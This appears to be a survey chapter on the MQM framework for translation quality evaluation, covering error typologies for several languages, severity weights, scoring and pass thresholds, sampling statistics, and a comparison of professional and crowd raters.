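Even some European languages need more detail than the core list provides. In Croatian, an adjective must match its noun in gender, number and case, so Klubička and colleagues extended the "agreement" category with subtypes for gender, number, case and person. They left the accuracy branch unchanged but removed typography, which was irrelevant to their questions, and added register for words such as *ženska* (roughly "broad") in a sentence about the first woman in space.

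The raters marked 100 sentences from each of three systems. The first was phrase-based, meaning it assembled translations from short stretches of text. The second was also phrase-based but used grammatical labels, and the third was neural. The researchers counted the words with errors, adding the two raters' marks together.

| Words with errors | Phrase-based | With grammatical labels | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
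| All agreement errors | 370 | 276 | 102 |
| Case | 222 | 122 | 46 |
| Number | 58 | 44 | 22 |
| Gender | 48 | 60 | 24 |

The subtypes show that grammatical labels helped with case, while the differences for number and gender were too small to be statistically significant. With only the "agreement" category, the researchers would have concluded that the labels helped with agreement in general. The neural system improved on all three subtypes. The subtypes account for only 328 of the 370 words in the first column, so the raters apparently marked the rest simply as "agreement", as the hierarchy allows.

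Even this tree did not separate agreement errors within a phrase, such as between an adjective and its noun, from those between words further apart, such as a subject and its verb. The researchers needed that distinction, so they sorted the errors again outside MQM. They found that grammatical labels had cut errors within phrases from 44 to 27 but had barely changed the longer-distance ones, which went from 32 to 31.

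Finer categories did not make the raters less consistent. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.53 for the parent category and between 0.53 and 0.56 for case, number and gender, but only 0.27 for register. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the raters discussed difficult sentences and counted as agreeing if they marked the same type of error anywhere in the same sentence. The researchers had no comparison group using the original core list, so they could not tell whether the new tree improved agreement.

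The usual lists have no category for some features of languages outside Europe. Chinese nouns mostly don't change form for number, so a category for number agreement has little use, but a counted noun needs the right measure word. "Three books" is *sān běn shū*, where *běn* is the measure word for bound volumes. *Sān zhāng shū*, with the measure word for flat sheets, is wrong, and a rater using Google's list would have to file it under "grammar" along with errors in tense and word order. QTLaunchPad's 2013 list has some examples specific to Japanese, but they are mostly about appearance, such as character width and emphasis dots.

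In *Data-driven Asian Adapted MQM Typology and Automation in Translation Quality Workflows*, Silva, Buchicchio and colleagues (2024) set out to test the effect of applying taxonomies designed for European languages to Asian languages. They proposed an adapted typology intended to make annotations more linguistically accurate and help automate translation evaluation.

MQM lacks a category for the choice of Arabic variety. In *LQM*, Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues (2026) had six raters apply MQM to translations between English and Arabic dialects by six language models. The raters labelled 60% of the 6,113 errors as mistranslations. They reported using this label for badly translated proverbs, wrong forms of address, and translations that slipped into Modern Standard Arabic or another dialect.

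Magdy and colleagues built a new hierarchy with six levels of language, from top to bottom: sociolinguistics (the choice of variety and register), pragmatics (intention and politeness), semantics, morphosyntax (word forms and word order), orthography, and graphetics (garbled characters). Of the 3,673 errors previously grouped under "mistranslation", 1,443 involved the wrong variety of Arabic, 544 were pragmatic, and 1,686 were semantic, including 572 wrong names.

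The new categories also separate problems that developers would have to fix in different ways. When the models translated into dialects, sociolinguistic errors made up 40% to 82% of errors, depending on the dialect. When they translated into English, 68% to 92% of errors were semantic.

The remaining counts in the two trees also match. Both include 322 cases of unidiomatic style, for example, though these fall under semantics in the new tree, a placement as debatable as any in MQM. The new tree therefore sorts the same errors differently, and the comparison does not show that raters using it would find more. It also does not prove that Arabic needs a new tree, because MQM's rules would have let the researchers add subtypes for dialect and politeness to the old one.

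Two raters independently marked 377 of the translations with the new categories. Where their highlighted spans overlapped, they agreed fairly well on the broad category (0.68 on the same chance-corrected scale as the Croatian figures) but less well on the exact type. The tree therefore comes in two versions, a detailed one for diagnosis and a lighter one for raters who need only the broad categories.

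## Severity levels, weights and the score of a passage

Raters record an error's severity separately from its category, which shows only what went wrong. W3C defines severity by the error's effect on the usability of the text. Most versions of MQM have four levels. The first three definitions in this table summarise Google's. The fourth is from the European Parliament's *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024), which explains how the Parliament marks the translations it orders.

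| Severity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A comment or preference that doesn't count as an error | The rater would have written "begin" instead of "start" |
| Minor | Readers would notice it, and it makes the text less clear, fluent or appealing, but it wouldn't mislead them | "They was expecting a report" |
| Major | May confuse or mislead readers, because it changes the meaning significantly or is in a prominent place | "Spanish" for "Italian" |
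| Critical | Makes the text unfit for use | A warning not to give more than 200 mg of a medicine becomes a warning not to give less |

Errors in the same category can differ in severity. Leaving the comma out of "Let's eat, grandma" is a major punctuation error because it changes the meaning. Transius warns that a punctuation error can be critical in a sensitive passage and insignificant elsewhere. Under Google's definition, a misspelling that is minor in the middle of an article could be major in the headline.

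Errors in the same category can also be much more serious in one set of translations than in another. In the 2021 study by Freitag and colleagues, raters graded 27% of the mistranslations from English into German as major, but 72% of those from Chinese into English. A score that gave every mistranslation the same penalty would not reflect this difference.

Google's raters have no critical level. Freitag and colleagues dropped it because what counts as critical usually depends on how people will use the text. A wrong dose may be disastrous in a patient leaflet but harmless in a novel. For general-purpose translation, they expected the distinction between major and critical to be highly subjective, and the distinction between true errors (major) and imperfections (minor) to be easier to make. A wrong dose therefore gets the same penalty as translating "Italian" as "Spanish".

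### From marks to a score

Google's formula gives each error a number of penalty points.

| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Non-translation | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral comment | 0 |

A rater's score for a segment is the sum of these penalties. If several raters mark the segment, the formula averages their scores, and a system's score is the average over all its segments:

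segment score = (sum of all raters' penalties) / (number of raters)

system score = (sum of segment scores) / (number of segments)

Lower scores are better. The best human translation into German in the 2021 study scored 0.75, or less than one minor error per segment, and the best machine translation scored 2.02. Because raters mark at most five errors, no segment can score worse than 25, which is also the penalty for a non-translation. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) reused these weights in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* to compare ways of choosing a program's output.

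Minor punctuation errors have a weight of only 0.1 because most involve details like spacing or the style of quotation marks, which don't affect the meaning and are easy for software to fix. Freitag and colleagues wanted these errors to affect the ranking only when systems were otherwise equal. The low weight had a large effect because a fifth of all errors in the German translations were punctuation errors. Tohoku, the best machine system, had more of them than its closest rivals, and they added 0.067 to its score. Almost all punctuation errors were minor, so at the full weight of 1 they would have added about 0.6. Tohoku's total would then have been about 2.6, behind OPPO and eTranslation, which would both have stayed below 2.5.

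The severity assigned to a single error can change a score considerably. Suppose "Non parliamo italiano" is translated as "I don't speak Spanish!", and a rater marks "I" and "Spanish" as major mistranslations and the exclamation mark as a minor punctuation error. The score is 5 + 5 + 0.1 = 10.1. If another rater marks the same errors in the same categories but considers "I" for "we" minor, perhaps because the speaker is obviously answering for a group, the score falls by 40% to 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1. Treating the exclamation mark as a matter of taste rather than an error changes the score by only 0.1.

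Averaging removes much of this effect. Three raters marked each of the 1,418 English-to-German segments, so if one rater changes one error from major to minor, the system's score falls by about 0.001. But eTranslation and Tencent's system scored 0.02 apart, so about 20 such changes in the same direction would have reversed their order.

### Why a major error costs five points

Freitag and colleagues fixed the weight of a minor error at 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major one. The MQM standard recommended 10. For each weight, they resampled the existing data, drawing many random samples and recomputing the ranking of systems each time, to see how much the ranking depended on which ratings were in the sample. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and telling the systems apart.

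They chose 5 because it ranked systems well, without measuring how much more a major error harms a reader than a minor one. Two later studies came closer to measuring this. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, had raters mark major and minor errors in English-to-German translations and then give each segment their own score out of 100. A weight of 4.8 for major errors best matched the raters' scores. Ding (2026), in *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, asked ten interpreters how many minor errors do as much damage to communication as one major error. The median and most common answer was 5.

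Neither result is strong independent support for the number. Kocmi and colleagues' raters first had to complete a tutorial that told them to give 80 to a short sentence with one minor error and 20 to the same sentence with one major error. Those scores deduct 20 points for the minor error and 80 for the major one, a ratio of 1 to 4, so the raters had already practised with a ratio close to the one the researchers found. Ding's consultation was informal and concerned speech, where a listener can't go back and reread.

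The exact weight matters little when systems differ clearly. If Freitag and colleagues had counted only major errors, just one pair of neighbouring systems would have swapped places in each language pair. Counting only minor errors, however, would have put the second-best Chinese-to-English translation overall, a human one, in last place.

Ding also tried different weights when comparing five interpreting programs with 26 human interpreters working from English into Chinese. At 5 to 1, one program, System B, beat 22 and 21 of the humans on two parts of a prepared speech, but only 3 and 6 on two parts of an interview. When Ding used weights of 3 to 1 or 10 to 1, or counted only major errors, System B beat 15 to 22 on the speech and 3 to 6 on the interview. It still did better on the speech than on the interview, but its exact rank on the speech varied with the weights.

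### The jump from minor to major

Since a major error counts five times as much as a minor one, the choice between the two for a borderline error can have a large effect on the score. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) object that some errors are clearly worse than minor without being major. They had 13 professional translators grade errors in English-to-Russian translations from 1 (barely noticeable) to 5 (critical). To compare the results with MQM, they counted grades 4 and 5 as major and grades 2 and 3 as minor, and ignored grade 1.

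The average segment had 1.74 errors of grade 4 or 5, 1.25 of grade 3 and 1.33 of grade 2. Under Popov and colleagues' conversion, these add up to about 11.3 penalty points. Counting grade 3 as major instead would raise the total to about 16.3.

The converted scores showed statistically significant differences between all eight systems, while scores from WMT's own error marks on the same texts divided the systems into only four groups. A likely explanation is that the translators worked much more slowly and marked about seven times as many errors. The finer grades can't explain the difference, because the conversion had already reduced them to major and minor.

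WMT's own guidelines now use finer grades as well. According to *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), they describe four, from a slight change of wording to a distortion that makes the translation unfaithful, with the lower two corresponding to minor and the upper two to major. FACET, an automatic evaluator, adds up the grades themselves, so two errors of grade 2 count as much as one of grade 4. Under Google's weights, a major error counts as much as five minor ones.

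### Do penalties add up?

Adding penalties assumes that each error lowers quality independently of the others, but one mistake can produce several errors. In an example from Kocmi and colleagues, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" into German as if "entered" meant typing something into a computer. The rater marked both the wrong verb and its auxiliary, so one misunderstanding would be penalized twice.

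A summed score can also make very different performances look alike. Ding's score is the number of major errors plus a fifth of the number of minor ones. On one part of the prepared speech, System B scored 7.0 and one of the interpreters scored 7.2. System B had four major errors of meaning and no minor omissions. The interpreter had one major error of meaning but left out 14 small details, including six items from lists. System B mostly said wrong things, while the interpreter mostly left things out, perhaps to protect the main message. Their ranking depends on the weight, because at 10 to 1 the interpreter would have come out ahead.

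The sum doesn't show whether a translation has a major error. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026) sorts WMT segments into good and bad, in one version with a cut-off of 5 points that is meant to allow several minor errors but no major ones. Five ordinary minor errors also reach the cut-off, so a segment with five of them is grouped with one that has a serious mistranslation. Researchers can avoid this by using the individual error annotations, which is a good reason to publish them along with the scores.

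Some evidence suggests that people don't judge translations by adding up penalties. *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation* (Gladkoff, Han and Gasova, 2025) cites studies by Waddington in which scores based only on deducting points correlated poorly with overall judgements of quality. In Kocmi and colleagues' study, raters' direct scores also matched WMT's earlier MQM scores better than a sum of the same raters' error marks did.

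### Weights for other purposes

Google chose its weights for ranking general-purpose translation systems, and other users have different priorities. The European Parliament multiplies minor errors by 50, major ones by 150 and critical ones by 1,500, a ratio of 1 to 3 to 30. It also gives each error type its own weight and divides the total by the length of the sample. In a sample of 1,500 characters, one critical error of a type with a weight of 1 lowers the mark from 100 to 0, and one major error of the same type lowers it by 10.

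Researchers also vary the weights. Magdy and colleagues used 1, 5 and 25 in their study of Arabic dialects. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) used the same weights and found that major and critical errors accounted for much of the difference between the systems' scores. WMT has used more than one formula. Its 2023 task for programs that judge translations without a reference gave critical errors a weight of 10 (*Unify word-level and span-level tasks*, 2023).

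These choices can reverse the ranking of two translations. Suppose one translation of a patient leaflet has a single critical error, the wrong dose, and another of the same length has four major errors that are misleading but not dangerous. The table shows their penalties before they are divided by length, with the European Parliament's figures divided by 50.

| Weights | Minor, major, critical | One critical error | Four major errors |
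|---|---|---|---|
| Early MQM recommendation | 1, 10, 100 | 100 | 40 |
| European Parliament | 1, 3, 30 | 30 | 12 |
| Magdy and colleagues | 1, 5, 25 | 25 | 20 |
| WMT 2023 task | 1, 5, 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Google, 2021 | 1, 5, no critical level | 5 | 20 |

The leaflet with the wrong dose scores worse under the first three sets of weights but better under the last two, a ranking that would make little sense for a hospital. Some users don't rely on the weights alone. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), a study of translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen, includes a scheme that fails any translation with a critical error, whatever its total score.

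The total score also mostly reflects accuracy. In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) split the penalties in five WMT test sets into adequacy and fluency penalties. When they compared systems two at a time, the total score favoured the same system as adequacy alone in 96% of cases and as fluency alone in 76%.

One possible reason is that errors of meaning carry heavier penalties, but the systems may also have differed more in accuracy than in fluency. To separate these explanations, Shayegh and colleagues calculated the ratio of the variation between systems to the variation among each system's own segments. Multiplying every fluency penalty by the same number would not change this ratio. It was still five times as high for adequacy as for fluency, so the choice of systems explains at least part of the result. Either way, a publisher choosing between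 two accurate systems would learn more from the fluency penalties than from the total.

### Longer segments

The research formula doesn't account for segment length. Kocmi and colleagues point out that repeating the whole text of a segment with two major errors raises the penalty from 10 to 20, although the quality hasn't changed. Similarly, five sentences that each contain one major error average 5 points when scored as separate segments, but score 25 as one paragraph-length segment.

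This makes it risky to compare scores from different years. English-to-German systems scored between 0.75 and 2.99 in the 2021 study, where a segment could be one or more sentences. In the part of WMT's 2023 data that Kocmi and colleagues examined, segments were whole paragraphs and the average score was about 7.1. The longer segments may explain the increase, as translation hadn't become several times worse. The choice of raters may also have contributed, since a second trained group gave the same 2023 translations an average of only 1.2.

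Comparisons within a test set are safer, because every system translates the same segments. Even there, longer segments can contain more errors and so tend to influence the average more.

An obvious remedy is to divide by length, as professional users of MQM usually do. Magdy and colleagues compute

score = 100 × (1 − total penalty / number of words),

and replace any negative result with 0. This works badly for short segments. Any translation of five words or fewer with a major error gets 0, so "I don't speak Spanish!" gets 0 whether "I" is a major error or a minor one. Dividing by length also didn't bring the error counts closer to the raters' own judgements in Kocmi and colleagues' study. The correlation between the number of major errors and the raters' scores was −0.52, but it weakened to −0.37 when the researchers divided the number by the length of the segment.

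Dividing the penalty total by length assumes that a text twice as long can contain twice as many errors and be equally good. Gladkoff and colleagues asked quality managers at three institutions how many minor errors they would accept in texts of 1 to 20 pages, and told them not to calculate. The managers accepted more errors in longer texts, but fewer per page. The researchers suggest that repeated errors gradually tire readers, which fits this result better than their other suggestion, that each further error bothers readers less than the one before. That would lead managers to accept more errors per page in longer texts. Their proposed method adds up the penalties in the usual way and changes only the total that is acceptable for a given length.

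## Quality thresholds and sample size in professional translation

A company that orders a translation usually receives only one translation and has to decide whether to accept it, whereas researchers mostly want to know which of several systems translates better. ASTM lists this "acceptance testing" among the purposes of its draft standard. Whether a translation is acceptable depends on what the client and the translator agreed. Ten small errors in 1,000 words may be fine in an internal memo but unacceptable in a contract.

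In professional translation, an MQM metric needs a list of error types, a scoring model, and a pass or fail rule. The project manager settles all three before anyone marks an error. In *Preliminary Stage*, the rule is a minimum score, or "cutscore". Many companies also automatically fail a translation that has a critical error. Transius links penalty points to several levels of quality.

### Penalty points per word

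Commercial jobs range from a few lines to whole manuals, so evaluators usually score them per word, as Magdy and colleagues did, with an optional weight for each error type:

penalty total = sum over all errors of (severity multiplier × weight of the error type)

raw score = 1 − (penalty total / number of words)

MQM's default multipliers are now 0 for a neutral comment, 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. Every error type has a weight of 1 unless the metric's designer changes it. Suppose a 100-word text has one major error and two minor ones. The penalty total is 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, or 0.07 points per word. The raw score is therefore 0.93, or 93 out of 100.

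Changing an error type's weight can have a large effect on the score. *Automatic Calculation & Follow-Up Stage* (2025), part of the same tutorial as *Preliminary Stage*, gives an example in which one type has a weight of 2. Two major errors of that type add 20 penalty points, twice as many as the ten minor errors elsewhere in the text.

Published versions of the formula differ, and one is wrong. *From Handcrafted Features to LLMs* (2024), a survey of automatic evaluators, has minus signs where the penalties should be added, so major errors raise the score and the 100-word text would get 1.03. Gladkoff and colleagues subtract the penalty points per 1,000 words from 100, which is legitimate but turns the same 93 into 30. To measure length, evaluators usually count the words of the source, but ISO 5060 also allows them to count the words of the translation, or characters, because some languages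 need far fewer words for the same content.

A score of 93 means that a text has 70 penalty points per 1,000 words. It sounds good partly because it looks like a percentage of correct text. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* even describes the raw score as the portion of the text without errors, but one wrong word can add 25 penalty points. The same paper gives the example of a legal client who requires at least 99.5, or no more than 5 points per 1,000 words, and a technical help forum that accepts 97.2, or 28 points. A score of 93 is well below both thresholds.

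### Calibrating the score to a tolerance

Raw scores are hard to use because nearly all acceptable translations score close to 100. The difference between 98.1 and 98.3 may matter, but few people would notice it in a report. A company with several kinds of content also has to remember a different pass mark for each.

In April 2024, the MQM Council published a calibrated scoring model to solve this. The client first sets a tolerance, A, which is the highest acceptable number of penalty points per 1,000 words. The client then picks a pass mark, T, that people find natural, such as 85. The formula stretches the scale so that a translation exactly at the tolerance scores exactly T:

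calibrated score = 100 − (100 − T) × (penalty points per 1,000 words) / A

In the paper's worked example, the tolerance is 20 points, the pass mark is 85 and the translation has 15.6 points per 1,000 words. Its raw score is 98.44, and its calibrated score is 100 − 15 × 15.6/20 = 88.3.

Calibration changes what the score means, but not which translations pass. A translation scores at least T only if it has no more than A points per 1,000 words, and the same translations would pass on the raw score with the right pass mark. If the legal client and the help forum both choose 85 as their pass mark, a translation with 6 points per 1,000 words scores 82 for the client and fails, but scores 96.8 for the forum and passes. The calibrated score shows how a translation compares with one client's limit, so people can't use it to compare the quality of translations made for clients with different limits.

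The tolerance therefore matters more than the formula. The simplest way to set it is to ask the people concerned how many minor errors they would accept in 1,000 words. One organisation used its own records instead. Its evaluators had marked errors for years but had accepted or rejected each translation on overall impression, rejecting some with two or three errors and accepting others with twenty. The organisation calculated the average number of errors at which translations became unacceptable and looked for weights that came closest to this threshold. It then tried the weights on live translations and asked evaluators whether the results matched their own judgement. This method bases the limit on real decisions, but those decisions varied so much that any single limit would contradict some of them.

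Translation software now includes these calculations. Smartling lets customers set the tolerance and updates the raw and calibrated pass marks to match. translate5, another translation program, can have an AI mark the errors and then calculate the score from penalties the project manager chose. The score changes when a reviewer deletes a false mark.

### Why longer texts may need stricter limits

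With a fixed tolerance per 1,000 words, a client who accepts 5 minor errors in 1,000 words must accept 50 in 10,000. One very large buyer of translations asked its evaluators to report whenever a score felt wrong, and found that the scores were too harsh on very short samples and too lenient on very long ones. The evaluators might fail a one-page sample for a single major mistranslation. A proportional threshold would then pass a seven-page sample with almost seven, but the evaluators wanted to fail it at three or four.

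*The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* explains this by priming, in which readers who notice one error tend to become more alert to the next. Two errors on one page, two on the next and three on the third can make a whole document seem careless, even if no single page is terrible.

The paper's third scoring model therefore replaces the proportional limit with a curve that flattens as the text gets longer. The 2024 paper describes the curve as logarithmic, and Gladkoff and colleagues gave an explicit formula in 2025:

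E(N) = a × ln(1 + b × N)

non-linear score = 100 − (100 − T) × (penalty total) / E(N)

Here N is the number of words checked, E(N) is the highest acceptable penalty total for that length, and ln is the natural logarithm. Two answers from the client are enough to determine the constants a and b. For a client who accepts 2 points in 250 words and 5 points in 1,000, a is 3.688 and b is 0.00288. The table compares the resulting limits with proportional ones.

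| Words checked | Proportional limit | Logarithmic limit | Logarithmic limit per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.25 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 3,000 | 15 | 8.4 | 2.8 |
| 5,000 | 25 | 10.1 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 12.5 | 1.3 |

With a pass mark of 80, a 3,000-word text with 9 penalty points passes under the proportional limit with a score of 88 and fails under the logarithmic limit with a score of 78.5. For this client, the two limits stay within 20% of each other between 579 and 1,460 words, so a company that always checks about 1,000 words gains little from using the logarithmic limit.

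When evaluators check only part of a document, the curve makes the limit depend on how much they read. Suppose a 20,000-word manual has 4 penalty points in every 1,000 words. An evaluator who checks 1,000 words finds 4 points, and the manual passes. One who checks 3,000 words finds 12 points against a limit of 8.4, and the same manual fails. Priming might justify a stricter limit for people who read the whole manual, but then the limit should depend on the manual's length, not the sample's. The translator could also improve the result by delivering the manual as twenty separate files, because the curve is more lenient per word for shorter texts.

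### Chance in small samples

Evaluators often check samples because highly qualified reviewers are scarce and expensive. A small sample can easily have a higher or lower error rate than the text it comes from. If errors occur independently at an average rate of 5 per 1,000 words, a 200-word sample contains one error on average, but has about a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of containing none.

The table shows how often translations would pass if the client allowed 5 minor errors per 1,000 words. It assumes that all errors are minor and independent, and that the evaluator finds every one in the sample.

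| True errors per 1,000 words | 200 words, at most 1 error | 1,000 words, at most 5 errors | 2,000 words, at most 10 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 91% | 96% | 99% |
| 5 | 74% | 62% | 58% |
| 10 | 41% | 7% | 1% |

With a 200-word sample, a translation with twice the permitted error rate passes 41% of the time. In statistical quality control, a set of methods that factories use to judge large batches from a few items, this is called the consumer's risk. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting good work, here 9% for a translation with half the permitted rate. Requiring an error-free sample would cut the consumer's risk to 14% but raise the producer's risk to 39%. Only a larger sample reduces both risks. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* assigns samples of less than about 250 words to statistical quality control, but it doesn't cover the methods themselves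 and refers readers to an ISO standard for inspecting goods.

If a reviewer checks all of a short text, such as a 200-word product label, there is no sampling uncertainty. The client can use the reviewer's findings to decide whether to accept the label or have its errors corrected. One label still provides little evidence about the translator, and the client can judge the translator better by combining the results from ten such labels.

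A 200-word sample from a long manual is too small to justify accepting the manual if the sample has no errors, or rejecting it if the sample has one or two minor ones. The evaluator needs to read more. But a single critical error, such as a wrong dose, makes the manual unfit for use however good the other pages are.

The American Translators Association's certification exam has candidates translate two passages of about 250 words, and two reviewers mark the work. The second reviewer can catch the first one's mistakes but can't correct for a candidate's luck in getting a passage with few difficult words, which the second passage helps to offset.

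Gladkoff, Sorokina and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Uncertainty in Translation Quality Evaluation (TQE)*, calculated how large a sample needs to be. They treated each sentence as either containing an error or not. If a share p of the n sentences in a sample contain errors, the true share should lie, with 95% confidence, within about

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

For a very good translation with one error per page of 15 sentences, the error rate per sentence, p, is about 0.07. Estimating this to within 0.02 takes 625 sentences, or about 10,000 words. Checking only one page gives an estimated range from zero to nearly three times the measured rate. The size of the whole text hardly matters once it is much larger than the sample, so a 10,000-word sample is about as informative for a project of a million words as for one of 200,000.

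Their formula works badly when there are few errors. In one example, a reviewer finds two minor errors in 400 words of a 1,000-word job, and the calculated range starts at zero even though the job contains at least those two errors. The 2025 paper by Gladkoff and colleagues recommends a better formula, the Wilson interval. For a 15-sentence page with one faulty sentence, it gives an error rate of about 1% to 30% of sentences.

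*The Multi-Range Theory* goes further and argues that quality scores for single segments make no sense. The objection is reasonable when one sentence's score is used to decide whether to accept a whole job. WMT uses segment scores differently, averaging them to compare systems, and how many ratings that requires is a separate question.

### How much of the theory rests on data

The statistical part follows mathematically from its assumptions, but *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* acknowledges that these are false for real texts. Errors aren't independent, since a translator who calls a valve a "tap" once will probably do it again. They also aren't evenly spread. If three people translate a manual and one is careless, most of the errors may be in that person's chapters, and a sample from the opening pages could miss them all. Clustering generally makes a sample less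 informative, so the 10,000-word figure is a best case and the warning about small samples applies even more strongly.

The boundaries between the ranges have weaker support. According to the 2024 paper, uncertainty stops being a serious problem at about 300 words. This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 calculations, which the same paper cites as showing that a stable rating needs more than 3,400 words and that even 2,000 words leave significant uncertainty. If the limit is 5 minor errors per 1,000 words, a 300-word sample passes only if it has at most one error, and a translation with twice the permitted rate would still pass about 20% of the time. The upper boundary, above which proportional limits cause problems, also moved from about 5,000 words in the 2024 paper to 3,000 in the 2025 paper.

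The main evidence for the curve is Gladkoff and colleagues' survey of quality managers at three institutions, and they print the exact answers from one of the three.

| Pages (250 words each) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable minor errors | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

A logarithmic curve accounts for 94.5% of the variation in these answers, compared with 4.4% for a proportional line. But the answers are exactly proportional up to five pages and then flatten. For two pages, the fitted curve gives a limit of 2.6 errors, where the institution allowed 2. The answers support stricter limits for long texts but not more lenient ones for short texts, for which the main evidence is the large buyer's experience.

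The managers also gave these numbers without reading any translations. The researchers asked about the lengths in random order and hid earlier answers, but telling the managers not to calculate may have suggested that a proportional answer was wrong.

Judgements of real translations provide a little evidence for the curve. Gladkoff and colleagues describe a 5,000-word marketing text, translated from English into German, that had 23 minor errors. It passed under a proportional limit, but expert reviewers rejected it. The curve would have allowed only 16 errors. Kocmi and colleagues found that dividing by length weakened the match with raters' scores, which also suggests that readers respond partly to the total, but most segments are far shorter than the texts the curve is meant for.

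Gladkoff and colleagues list better agreement between raters among the benefits of their method, but acknowledge that they haven't measured it. They propose controlled studies in which experts accept or reject whole translations, to check which limits best predict those decisions.

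## Professional translators compared with crowd workers

In 2018, Hassan and colleagues claimed that their program translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. Other researchers replied that professional translators could still tell human and machine translations apart, even where crowd workers could not. In 2021, Freitag and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale by asking professionals to re-evaluate translations that WMT had ranked in 2020.

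### Four evaluations of the same translations

For English to German, the study covered 1,418 segments from 130 documents. The ten systems were seven programs and three human translations, including Human-P, the deliberate paraphrase. For Chinese to English, it covered 2,000 segments from 155 documents, translated by eight programs and two human translators. The researchers chose WMT's top-ranked programs and added others for variety.

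They compared four sets of judgements.

| Evaluation | Raters | Method | Ratings per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2020, English–German | 100 researchers and translators | 0 to 100 | 0.47 |
| WMT 2020, Chinese–English | 115 crowd workers | 0 to 100 | 0.86 |
| Crowd scale | 276 crowd workers for German, 70 for English | 0 to 6 | 1 |
| Professional scale | 6 professional translators per language pair | 0 to 6 | 3 |
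| MQM | 6 other professional translators per language pair | Error marking | 3 |

WMT's averages are below one because many ratings failed its quality checks. WMT also rated only some of each system's documents, and the selection differed between systems. Freitag and colleagues' professionals judged all ten translations of every document they received, in random order and without knowing where each came from. The researchers rotated the documents through all 20 possible groups of three raters, so that no one group's habits would dominate. Each MQM rater marked about 7,000 German segments or 10,000 English ones.

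### How the rankings changed

The table shows the English–German scores, with ranks in brackets. Lower MQM scores are better. Online-A and Online-B are public translation services that WMT keeps anonymous.

| System | WMT 2020 | Crowd scale | Professional scale | MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-B | 0.57 (1) | 5.31 (1) | 5.16 (1) | 0.75 (1) |
| Human-A | 0.45 (4) | 5.20 (2) | 4.90 (2) | 0.91 (2) |
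| Human-P | 0.30 (10) | 5.04 (5) | 4.32 (3) | 1.41 (3) |
| Tohoku | 0.47 (3) | 5.11 (3) | 3.95 (4) | 2.02 (4) |
| OPPO | 0.50 (2) | 5.03 (6) | 3.79 (5) | 2.25 (5) |
| eTranslation | 0.31 (9) | 5.02 (7) | 3.68 (7) | 2.33 (6) |
| Tencent | 0.39 (6) | 5.06 (4) | 3.77 (6) | 2.35 (7) |
| Huoshan | 0.33 (7) | 5.00 (8) | 3.65 (8) | 2.45 (8) |
| Online-B | 0.42 (5) | 4.95 (9) | 3.60 (9) | 2.48 (9) |
| Online-A | 0.32 (8) | 4.85 (10) | 3.32 (10) | 2.99 (10) |

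Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. They did the same for Chinese to English, where the human translations had MQM scores of 3.43 and 3.62 and the machine translations scored between 5.03 and 5.85. WMT's crowd workers rated only one of those two human translations and ranked it last of nine.

Crowd workers also saw much smaller differences than professionals did. On the 0 to 6 scale, they rated the best German human translation 0.20 points above the best program, compared with 1.21 points for professionals. Earlier research by Castilho and colleagues suggests this is because crowd workers tend to be more tolerant of subtle errors.

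Kendall's tau, calculated from the published ranks, shows how closely each evaluation matched the MQM ranking.

| Evaluation | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| WMT 2020 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Crowd scale | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Professional scale | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Freitag and colleagues report a low correlation between WMT's scores and MQM for German and a negative one for Chinese to English. One translation has a large effect on each result. Removing Human-P raises the tau for German from 0.29 to 0.50. In Chinese to English, the human translation that WMT ranked last scores far better than the others under MQM, so Pearson's correlation, which takes the size of the gaps into account, is about −0.69. Among the eight programs alone, tau is 0.29.

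Even that figure depends on how WMT adjusted for harsh and lenient raters. The crowd workers' unadjusted average scores for the eight programs lie within 1.5 points of one another on the 100-point scale, and ranking the programs by those averages gives a tau of −0.36.

### The errors behind the ranking

Mistranslation was the most common error type in both language pairs. It was followed by punctuation (20.3% of errors) and awkward style (14.6%) in German, and by grammar (13.8%) and punctuation (11.1%) in English.

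| | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslations, as a share of all errors | 33.2% | 42.2% |
| All accuracy errors | 41.7% | 51.7% |
| All fluency errors | 34.2% | 29.8% |
| Share of accuracy errors that were major | 24.2% | 69.3% |
| Share of fluency errors that were major | 1.8% | 10.5% |
| Accuracy's share of the programs' penalty points | 62% | 70% |

Accuracy errors dominate the scores because they are more common and raters grade them as major far more often. Ranking the systems by accuracy penalties alone therefore gives almost the same order as the full score, as does counting only major errors.

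Accuracy errors also account for most of the gap between human and machine translations. The average program had 1.58 more penalty points per segment than the ordinary German human translations, and 1.04 of those points came from accuracy errors. For Chinese to English, accuracy errors accounted for 1.30 of the 1.80 points. The programs' English was nearly as fluent as the translators', with a fluency penalty of 0.59 compared with 0.54.

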